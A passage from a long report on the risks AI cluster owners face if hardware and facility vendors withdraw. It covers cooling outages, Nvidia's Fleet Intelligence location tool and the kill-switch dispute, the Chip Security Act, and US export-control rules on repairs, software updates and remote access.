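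When the cooling fails, the owner has very little time. Suppose a hall uses 10 megawatts and 50,000 litres of water circulate through its cooling system. If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water warms by almost 3°C a minute, or 20°C in seven minutes. If the pumps stop too, the small amount of coolant in the cold plates heats up much faster, and the chips have to slow down or shut off within seconds. A larger tank of cold water would give the owner more time, but a repair crew from another city would still arrive too late.

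A cooling failure in November 2025 stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours. CME's systems were in CyrusOne's data centre in Aurora, Illinois. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors there didn't follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose, although the site never lost power. CME said that the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and caused several chillers to fail.

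de Wet (2025), in *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*, describes the cooling as N+2, which means that the site had two more units than it needed. Spare chillers can cover for one that breaks, but they are much less useful when a mistake affects the whole system. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classes the outage as a mechanical single-point failure. CyrusOne's own account points more to people and procedures, although Carrier Management (2025) notes that the site was an older one running on older systems.

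CyrusOne brought in more engineers and equipment to restore the cooling, which it could do quickly because no supplier had withdrawn. It later changed its cold-weather procedures, increased training and added backup cooling, as Dey reported for Reuters. An owner that had just lost its cooling contractor would have new people operating unfamiliar equipment, and they could just as easily make things worse. If the owner gets enough warning, it should have the outgoing staff train their replacements through at least one winter and one summer.

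CME had sold the building to CyrusOne in 2016 and leased it back for 15 years, so it didn't control the cooling. An AI developer that puts its own servers in a leased building is in the same position. Its lease may provide compensation or a right to leave, but neither restores cooling during an outage. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to switch to it because it expected a short outage. Few AI developers have an idle second training cluster to switch to.

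Large technology companies have cooling failures too. In May 2026, an AWS data centre in northern Virginia overheated and had to shut down, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*. AWS moved customers' traffic to other facilities while it brought more cooling online. An owner with only one site can't do this, so it has to be able to shut the cluster down safely and restart it later.

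### Who could take over the work

Most of the owner's cooling and power contractors would be easier to replace than Nvidia. The table gives a judgement for each kind of supplier, assuming the owner has manuals, passwords and some spares.

| Supplier of | Where the owner could turn | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers and cables | Other makers, or stock bought in advance | Low, if the switches accept other makers' parts |
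| Ethernet switches | Another switch maker | Moderate: the owner must test routing and congestion control |
| InfiniBand switches | Spares and used equipment | High: changing to Ethernet is a large project |
| Coolant and filters | Other suppliers | Low, after compatibility tests |
| Coolant distribution units | Pump and controls contractors, or another maker's unit | Low for routine work, moderate for repairs |
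| Chillers, towers and pipes | Local mechanical contractors or the owner's staff | Low for routine work, moderate for control faults |
| Backup power equipment | Electrical contractors or rental companies | Low for routine work, moderate for large replacements |

Chillers and coolant distribution units run their makers' own control software, which an outside contractor may lack the tools to change. The contractor can still replace standard pumps, valves and sensors, and may be able to fit new controls if the maker's can't be repaired. An owner could find out how much a contractor can do by having one service a single unit while the maker is still available to correct mistakes.

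Facility contractors also tend to be local. If a foreign government ordered its companies to stop serving a cluster, the people who clean the cooling towers could probably keep working, while a foreign switch maker might have to comply. A local contractor that represents a foreign chiller maker might keep its technicians but lose its supply of original parts.

The owner can judge its power suppliers in the same way. According to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026), power is still the leading cause of serious data-centre outages. The power problems come mainly from generators, the switches that transfer the load to them, and uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which carry the load until the generators start. Many electrical contractors can maintain this equipment, but a large replacement unit may take months to arrive.

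Power faults can also stop the cooling. At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), an inverter failed in one UPS. All three sets of chillers and water pumps stopped, and the data centre overheated. Staff began shutting down computers to reduce the heat. They restored the cooling by connecting the affected equipment directly to the utility's supply, which let them restart the computers before they knew why the inverter had failed. An owner whose UPS supplier had withdrawn could do the same while looking for a replacement, but a brief dip in the utility's voltage could then shut down its servers.

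## Location reporting and remote shut-off

Lawmakers, buyers and the Chinese government have all asked whether Nvidia can remotely shut off the accelerators it sells. If it could, an owner could not solve the problem by hiring another company, as it could if its chiller contractor left. People answering the question often confuse three abilities that a vendor may have: locating an accelerator, refusing it updates and support, and disabling it.

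| What the vendor does | Effect on a running accelerator | Whether Nvidia can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Locates it | None | Yes, if the operator runs Nvidia's monitoring tool |
| Refuses it updates and support | None at first; faults and security flaws build up | Yes |
| Disables it | It stops or slows down | Nvidia says no, but its vGPU software slows virtual machines that have no valid licence |

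### What Fleet Intelligence collects

To use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool, a customer installs a small program called an agent on each server and views the results on a website run by Nvidia. Nvidia distributes the agent through ordinary Linux package managers and Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes clusters. The agent's source code is public, so outsiders can check what it does.

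The agent first records a description of the machine, which it updates if something changes. It then sends regular measurements, according to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*. Nvidia (2026) lists each accelerator's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory, workload and error codes, along with the server's processor, disk and network use. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that the website also shows each machine's driver, CUDA and operating system versions.

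These lists don't include a customer's training data or model, but anyone who could see the measurements would know when a developer had started a large training run, how many accelerators it was using and how old its drivers were. They could also tell from the version numbers whether the customer was running frozen software after a withdrawal.

The agent can only read data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also use attestation to check that the parts are genuine and unaltered. The A100 predates these generations, so its owners may be unable to enrol.

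Nvidia has developed a way to estimate an accelerator's location from its own data and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A delay limits how far away the machine can be, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a machine and gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the machine is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. The same answer wouldn't show whether the machine was in Singapore or neighbouring Malaysia. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't specified how it will verify locations in audits.

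It's also unclear how much of the data Nvidia itself sees. The agent sends its measurements to Nvidia's cloud service, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the tool. An owner concerned about this should have its contract state who can see the data and for what purpose.

If Nvidia closed an owner's account, the owner would lose access to the website, but its accelerators would keep running. The owner could still use DCGM, Nvidia's local monitoring software, which Jacobs says lacks a central display. The agent can also pass its data to Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring program, so a competent operations team could build its own display.

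### Who has to run it

Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026. It wants them to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products when they are audited by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Colossus alone held about that many in 2024, so most of the accelerators Nvidia has sold are probably not enrolled.

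The tool had been largely optional until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The main exception was Southeast Asia, where companies had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia hadn't said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

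Nvidia hasn't made clear whether the November requirement covers accelerators that a neocloud has already installed. The announcement applies to providers and doesn't distinguish between old and new purchases. A neocloud should probably expect to enrol everything it can, since an audit of only its newest machines would do little to find missing accelerators. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave no date by which providers must comply.

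Nvidia has announced no penalty for refusal, so its strongest options are commercial. It could withhold partner status, delay the provider's next order, or decline to renew its support. None of these would stop an installed accelerator from working, though a neocloud that couldn't buy the next generation might soon lose its customers.

Software licences could give Nvidia a faster way to pressure a neocloud. A provider that relied on Nvidia's own licence server for vGPU could lose the use of its virtual machines within about a week. But it isn't clear that Nvidia is allowed to end a paid licence early because a provider refuses to install a monitoring tool. Nvidia would have a stronger case if new contracts or an export rule required the tool. Otherwise, it could wait for the subscription to end and refuse to renew it.

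A developer that uses all its accelerators for its own models isn't a neocloud in the usual sense, so the requirement shouldn't apply to it. It's less clear whether the requirement applies to a developer outside the United States that rents out part of its cluster, as SpaceX does to Anthropic. Such a developer should get a written answer from Nvidia before it signs up its first tenant.

Nvidia also inspects customers' sites after delivery, and said in November that it would continue to do so. These inspections don't depend on the tool, but they haven't ended doubts about where its chips go. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected chip diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed's data-centre landlord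 in Malaysia terminated its contract in April and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. A landlord can cut off power to accelerators it doesn't own, whether or not their maker can disable them.

### Whether Nvidia's chips contain a kill switch

A kill switch is a built-in way to disable a device remotely. In mid-2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator Nvidia made for China. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged backdoor (a hidden means of access), according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

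Nvidia denied the claim in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, which stated that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). When Nvidia introduced its monitoring service in December 2025, it repeated the denial and added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. That is consistent with Fleet Intelligence, which locates accelerators through software that the customer installs.

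Nvidia has an interest in denying that it can shut off its accelerators remotely, because few foreign companies would buy one that an American supplier could turn off. A false denial would also be a serious risk, since a single proven case would damage its sales everywhere. Outsiders can read the Fleet Intelligence agent's code, but this can't settle the matter, because the accelerator's firmware is closed and a hidden function could be in the firmware or the chip itself.

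The record of accelerators in use in China is better evidence of whether Nvidia can shut them off remotely than either side's statements. The Shenzhen repair trade grew because owners there had kept banned A100s and H100s running for years. If Nvidia had a working kill switch and the US government knew about it, the government would have had a strong reason to demand its use on smuggled chips. The financial company with an air-gapped site also appears to run its accelerators without any contact with Nvidia.

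This makes it unlikely that A100s and H100s need regular permission from Nvidia to run. It doesn't rule out a hidden function that nobody has used, and it's weaker evidence about Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which owners have had for less time. A buyer with a lot at stake could pay a laboratory to examine a few accelerators, but even a careful examination could miss a hidden function.

Nvidia could also add a restriction later, because it writes the drivers and signs the firmware. A new version could slow or stop an accelerator under certain conditions. An owner that installs its own updates could decline that version, but an owner has less protection if the vendor operates the machines, as AWS does in its AI Factories.

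### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require companies to prove that exported AI chips are where they should be. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. By July, the Senate's package of amendments was due to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office.

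The Act wasn't yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include it in the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances were good. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the Act's text had changed very little.

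The version that Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. Despite its name, it doesn't have to be part of the chip. The Commerce Department could accept any of these:

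- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a US-based company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks based on network delay
- another method that the department finds convincing

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people couldn't inspect every large cluster abroad, especially as they would also write the rules and process licences, so most of the checking would fall to exporters and their customers. According to Eastland, Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia now requires its own tracking tool, which makes that objection harder for it to make.

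The requirement would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip. It excludes chips in the United States, so a developer with an American cluster could ignore it. A developer whose accelerators were already running abroad probably wouldn't have to add anything unless it moved or sold them. But Huizenga's text would also let Commerce verify the ownership and location of chips that someone "has" exported, and keep a record of them. It sets no starting date for that power, so it might cover older accelerators too.

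A US company that vouches for the chips must certify that it keeps secure control of their operation and disposal, and of any repairs it carries out or supervises. An owner planning to use an independent workshop for repairs would need to check whether chips sent there still met that condition.

The deadlines in the June text are long. This table assumes that the Act becomes law in mid-December 2026:

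| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes its first study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require those stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the study | December 2030 |

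In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises these delays and points out that the May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic mechanism. Rehman also wants random or short-notice inspections, because a dishonest owner could prepare for an inspection it expected. Rehman has no legal background but is right that the stronger mechanisms could take about four years.

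Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the Act could lead to a kill switch. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an earlier version of the Act would have had Commerce study mechanisms that reduce a chip's performance or disable it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

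That reply overstates what the Act says. The Act wouldn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a device can work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) already contained this clause. But the clause wouldn't forbid Commerce to require either one, and Huizenga's text leaves Commerce's other export powers intact. Commerce could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use. Even so, the Act wouldn't make an accelerator stop working if it failed a location check. Commerce could require companies to report the failure after they had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, and the owner might then find it harder to get licences for further purchases.

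### Accelerators that need permission to keep working

Some researchers and policymakers want accelerators that work only with a current permit. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions a 2025 proposal from an American lawmaker for location checks and boot restrictions, which would prevent an accelerator from starting without approval. Other proposals would require approval repeatedly during the accelerator's life.

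The vendor or a government would issue a signed permit for a particular accelerator, valid for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing. The accelerator would check the signature much as it checks its firmware. When the permit ran out, the accelerator would slow down or stop until it received another. Nvidia's vGPU licences already work similarly. An owner can avoid those by running its programs on bare metal, but couldn't avoid a check built into the accelerator.

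Supporters want these permits because location reporting can't stop anyone from using missing accelerators. If 1,000 disappear, investigators may need years to find them. If the accelerators needed a new permit every 90 days, they would lose most of their value to a smuggler within three months. Supporters also hope governments would allow more exports if they could withdraw permission later. The same system could enforce an international agreement to limit large training runs, since the authorities could stop issuing permits to a developer that broke the agreement.

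For an honest owner, permits would remove much of the protection that comes with buying hardware. Suppose a developer owned 100,000 accelerators with 90-day permits that expired on evenly spread dates. If the issuer stopped renewing permits, the developer would lose the use of about 1,100 accelerators a day and have none running after three months. If every permit expired on the same date, the whole cluster would stop that day. Spare accelerators wouldn't help, because they would need permits too.

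Security is a serious objection. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key, or found a flaw in the check, might be able to disable accelerators belonging to thousands of companies. Nvidia points out that its GPUs are also in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. A rule limited to data-centre accelerators would exclude most of those uses, but an attack on a few large clusters could still cause a lot of damage.

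The system could also fail without an attacker. A clock error like the one that blocks vGPU licence requests could stop a training run on an entire cluster. A long grace period would reduce that danger but give a smuggler more time to use stolen accelerators.

Foreign buyers would have to trust whoever issued the permits. A French or Indian developer might fall out with Washington three years after buying a cluster. It could then buy from AMD or a Chinese company instead, although AMD, as an American company, might have to follow the same rule. According to TweakTown, Nvidia believes such hardware controls would undermine trust and harm American economic and security interests. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose the rule, since it would lose sales, but the Chinese regulator's demands show that even a suspected kill switch can cause trouble with a major customer.

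Permits also wouldn't affect the accelerators that owners already have, unless they could support the check and their owners installed new firmware for it. A developer that bought H100s in 2024 could keep using them without a permit. If it replaced some of them after such a rule took effect, its oldest accelerators might be the only ones in the cluster that could run without permission.

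## What allows or forces a vendor to withdraw

Nvidia could stop providing updates, repairs and spare parts without using a kill switch, either by choice or because a government ordered it to. An owner can negotiate with a vendor that has chosen to stop, and can sometimes sue it, but neither helps much if the vendor is obeying an export rule.

### Ending a support contract

A vendor can withdraw most easily by letting its contract expire. Support contracts usually run for a fixed term, and if the vendor provides the service until the term ends and then declines to renew, the owner normally has no claim for breach of contract. Leaving early is harder because the vendor generally needs a reason named in the contract, such as an unpaid bill or a serious breach. Some contracts let either side leave without a reason after giving notice, and an owner's lawyers should look for such a clause before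 signing.

An owner can protect itself with an option to renew at an agreed price for a set number of years. It can also ask for a right to a final purchase, which would require the vendor to sell it a stated number of spares and hand over the latest firmware before withdrawing. Only a large buyer is likely to get these terms, but a small one could still ask for six months' notice.

If a vendor stops work in the middle of a contract, a court would normally award the owner the extra cost of buying the same thing elsewhere. That works well for chiller maintenance but badly for accelerators, since Nvidia is the only source of new ones for an Nvidia server. The contract may also limit the award, as Nvidia's exclusion of lost profits does. American courts can also order a seller to deliver goods that the buyer can't get elsewhere, but they rarely force a company to keep doing skilled work for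 a customer it wants to leave. An owner would therefore have a better chance of getting spares it had already ordered than of getting Nvidia's engineers back.

An owner that hears rumours of a withdrawal can act before a delivery is missed. Under the commercial code that nearly all American states use for sales of goods, a buyer with reasonable grounds for doubt can demand a written assurance that the seller will perform. If the seller doesn't give one within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the buyer can treat the contract as broken and look for parts elsewhere.

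### What leaving would cost the vendor

A vendor earns much more from a large customer's next order than from its support fees. A customer with 100,000 accelerators would pay Nvidia $450 million a year for AI Enterprise at list price, and another $1 billion if it replaced a quarter of them every year at $40,000 each. If Nvidia cut the customer off, it would risk losing both sums, and AMD or Google might win the orders.

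Nvidia would lose less by dropping a customer while accelerators were scarce, because it could sell the same chips to someone else. The harm to its reputation would last longer. Other large buyers would wonder whether they might be next, and some would pay more for a second supplier. Dropping a paying customer without a legal reason would damage the same trust that Nvidia says kill switches would undermine.

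American antitrust law generally lets even a dominant company choose its customers, but it gives companies less freedom to use their control of spare parts to shut out competitors. When Kodak stopped selling copier parts to independent repair firms, they sued, and in 1992 the Supreme Court allowed their case to go to trial. The ruling would help a repair company if Nvidia withheld parts to keep the repair business for itself. It would be less help to an owner that Nvidia no longer wanted to serve at all.

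European law gives existing customers more protection. In a 1978 case about the banana supplier United Brands, the European Court of Justice held that a dominant company can't cut off a long-standing customer that places ordinary orders, unless it has a good justification. An order from the US government might count as a justification, but a European owner could at least make Nvidia defend a decision to cut it off.

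Nvidia may also face conflicting demands. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020, it required the company to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, China's market regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia violated the country's anti-monopoly law over that deal. A vendor could therefore lose money in China even for a withdrawal that American law requires.

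### Whether a vendor would leave over safety alone

No major accelerator maker is known to have promised to cut off a customer over safety alone. A general worry about a customer's model also isn't one of the grounds on which Nvidia's software agreement lets the company end a paid licence early. A vendor that believed a customer was training a dangerous model might still want to withdraw, because its staff objected to helping or its directors worried about lawsuits or public anger if the model caused serious harm.

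A hardware vendor also knows little about what its customers build. Nvidia couldn't learn from Fleet Intelligence what a model can do, so it would have to rely on the developer, the press or a government.

A vendor would achieve little by ending support, even if it were sure of the danger. The accelerators would keep running, so a training run due to finish in two months would probably finish. Refusing the next order would limit the developer more and carry less legal risk, since a customer without a long-term purchase contract, such as SpaceX, would have nothing to enforce. But the developer could then buy from another supplier. If Nvidia and AMD agreed to refuse it together, they could face an antitrust claim for organising a boycott, however good their motives.

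Cloud vendors have more power to withdraw than hardware vendors, and clearer grounds for doing so. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after finding support for reports of mass surveillance, which its terms forbid. Microsoft owned the machines, could act at once, and could cite a rule in its terms, none of which is usually true of a hardware vendor.

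A vendor is therefore unlikely to drop a large customer over safety concerns alone. It would be more willing if the customer had also broken a law or a contract, because it could then give a reason its lawyers could defend.

### How export law follows a product after its sale

BIS controls exports of American goods, software and technical knowledge through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which still apply after a product leaves the United States. A company may need a licence to ship the product from one foreign country to another, which the EAR call a reexport, or to change the product's user or use within a country, which they call a transfer (in-country).

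BIS can restrict a particular customer by adding it to the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send that customer the items named in its entry, and some entries cover everything subject to the EAR. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip diversion, to the list, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed's existing accelerators kept working, but Nvidia now needs a licence to ship it goods that the rules cover.

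The restriction can extend to software updates. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) describes a settlement with Lambda Research, a small American company that makes optical-design software. BIS alleged 66 violations, and 54 of them were automatic updates to two listed customers, Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and the Chinese company SiCarrier. BIS counted each update as a separate export.

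SiCarrier had received its software before BIS listed the company in December 2024, but Lambda failed to switch off the updates and sent seven more. BIS also charged Lambda for selling six annual support subscriptions to Huawei Japan. The software was in the EAR's least restricted category, so a vendor can't assume that an update is safe to send just because the software is ordinary.

Lambda won't have to pay its suspended $2 million penalty if it obeys the settlement, but other vendors have paid far more. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to a penalty of over $252 million for 56 shipments to the listed Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The penalty was the legal maximum, about twice the value of the goods. A vendor that might pay twice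 the price of every part it sends has a strong reason to stop all service to a newly listed owner on the first day and apply for a licence afterwards.

Foreign vendors can be subject to the same rules. BIS settled with Bosch, a German company, over about $72 million of sensors and software for Huawei that Bosch had made outside the United States. The EAR covered them because they were made with American technology. An owner can't count on a Taiwanese or German supplier to replace an American one.

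Mondaq's *BIS Changes EAR Regarding The Provision Of Keys To Unlock Object Code* explains that, under a 2023 change, a licence key needs the same export authorisation as the software it unlocks, even if the customer received the software before the restriction. A listed owner that already had vGPU might therefore be unable to get its next licence file from Nvidia. Technical help can also require an export licence. Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026) notes that a support ticket, a remote login or instructions on a video call may transmit controlled technical information.

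The EAR generally don't cover software published for anyone to download, so a listed owner could still use new versions of Linux and the open part of Nvidia's driver. It couldn't get the signed firmware that goes with them unless Nvidia had a licence or the EAR didn't cover it.

An owner may also face restrictions because of its parent company. A BIS rule would extend restrictions from certain listed companies to affiliates they own, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). Unless BIS extends the suspension, an owner with a listed majority shareholder could lose its suppliers that month, even if it is not listed itself.

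### When the original sale broke the rules

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to sell, use, store or service an item if they know that someone has broken the rules in connection with it. It applies to the vendor, the owner and any independent repairer. If Nvidia learns that a smuggler supplied a cluster's H100s, it can't lawfully repair them, even if the current owner bought them in good faith.

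In November 2026, BIS may have made this problem much wider. A 2023 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China or another restricted country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says the phrase has always covered data centres where such a company remotely uses more than 50 percent of the computing power. Suppose a Malaysian company openly bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 to rent 3,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Perhaps nobody thought the sale needed a licence, but on BIS's reading it did if the exporter knew about the plan. In that case, Nvidia could now break the law by repairing the servers.

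BIS had been more lenient in May. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to receive advanced chips. But it told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, they didn't have to stop using or servicing chips "because of this guidance". The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reads this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a licence.

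BIS addressed the relief to operators and didn't mention the vendors that repair their machines. It also applies only to the May guidance, so an operator with a problem under November's interpretation shouldn't rely on it.

A vendor or owner that discovers an old violation can report it to BIS, which encourages self-reporting, and ask for permission to keep using or servicing the equipment. Until BIS answers, a cautious vendor will probably not repair broken servers.

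### Exceptions for replacement parts and bug fixes

The EAR contain exceptions that allow some repairs without an individual licence. One, called RPL, lets a supplier replace a broken part in lawfully exported equipment. The replacement has to be one for one, and the owner must destroy the broken part or send it back.

RPL doesn't let an owner build up a new stock of spares abroad. As the owner uses spares that lawfully came with the original shipment, a supplier may replace them, but it can't add more for future use. A foreign owner that bought 1,000 accelerators with 20 spares could therefore keep its pool at 20. If it had bought no spares, it could get a replacement only after something broke. Owners outside the United States should order their spares together with the cluster.

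Another exception, TSU, covers software updates that only correct errors and don't add to what the software does. The update must go to the customer that lawfully received the original software. A patch for the 60-day hang might qualify, but a driver that added support for a new accelerator wouldn't. Nvidia often puts both kinds of change in the same release, so it might have to make a separate version for the restricted customer, and it would have little reason to do that.

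BIS allows only a few exceptions for advanced chips, and RPL was still one of them after a 2024 amendment. Neither RPL nor TSU can override General Prohibition Ten, and suppliers generally can't use them for a company on the Entity List. The exceptions therefore help ordinary owners in restricted countries much more than owners that BIS has singled out.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

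Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. BIS released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 to stop this. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on publication three days later. BIS is accepting comments for 60 days.

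Section 744.24 matters most to owners. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, BIS takes its maximum number of operations per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates how much hardware it takes to pass the limit:

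| Hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The limit applies to the computing power that the restricted companies can use, however large the cluster is. An owner with 10,000 H100s could rent 500 to a Chinese company and stay below the limit. The rule also counts access through intermediaries, so if the owner rented another 300 to a Singaporean startup that was training a model for the same Chinese company, the total would be 800, or about 12.7 million TPP. Linked data centres count together, so the owner couldn't avoid the limit by splitting the work between two linked sites.

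BIS excludes computing that a company uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that ranks products in an online shop. The exclusion requires a report to BIS and doesn't cover any system that generates text, images or other new content.

Section 744.24 can apply to chips installed years ago. If their owner starts giving a restricted company more computing power than the limit, BIS treats the new use as a transfer, and the owner needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that this binds whoever has the chips, including an owner that had no part in the original shipment. Data centres that already provided this much access must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue.

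BIS may not have the power to do all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say that providing computing power as a service wasn't subject to the EAR. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. An owner could challenge the rule in court, but its vendors would probably obey it in the meantime.

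Suppliers also have to check their customers' customers. They should ask a foreign data centre how it screens the companies that use it and how it checks who owns and controls them. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. An owner that keeps its customer list secret could therefore lose its supply of new accelerators even if it has no Chinese customers.

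BIS can act faster than it could by issuing a public rule. It can notify a vendor by letter that shipments to a particular customer or country now need a licence. An owner might first learn of the letter when its order fails to arrive.

Law firms expect these changes to affect private contracts. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to ban restricted uses in their contracts and to include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. If vendors follow this advice, future support contracts will give them more ways to end support early. An owner should ask for a chance to correct an honest mistake before the vendor ends support.

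### Whether spare parts, firmware and drivers need a licence

For a data centre above the limit, a replacement accelerator needs the same licence as a new one, because section 744.24 has no exception for repairs. National Law Review (2026) notes that no licence exception is available under the section unless BIS provides one, so RPL, the exception for replacement parts, wouldn't help.

The rules are less clear for software. Section 744.24 covers software associated with the restricted chips and servers. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists the control numbers, the codes BIS uses to classify products, but firmware and drivers don't appear by name. Some of the codes are mainly for software that helps design or make chips, which a driver doesn't do. Others are for software with encryption and might include a driver or a signed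 firmware file.

The answer therefore depends on how the vendor has classified each file:

| What a data centre above the limit needs | Whether section 744.24 requires a licence |
|---|---|
| An accelerator, or a tray or server containing accelerators | Yes |
| A fan, power supply or ordinary cable | Probably not |
| Firmware or a driver | Only if its classification is on the list |
| A licence key | If the software it unlocks needs one |
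| Repair advice | Only if it includes controlled technical information |

An owner can ask its vendors for these classifications now and keep them with its frozen software. Even a file that isn't on the list could be prohibited if the data centre is breaking the rule, because General Prohibition Ten could then stop Nvidia from servicing the chips at all. An owner with a large Chinese customer and no licence by 17 February could lose vendor support for its whole cluster, including the accelerators it rents to others.

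### New licences for five countries and the pause in shipments

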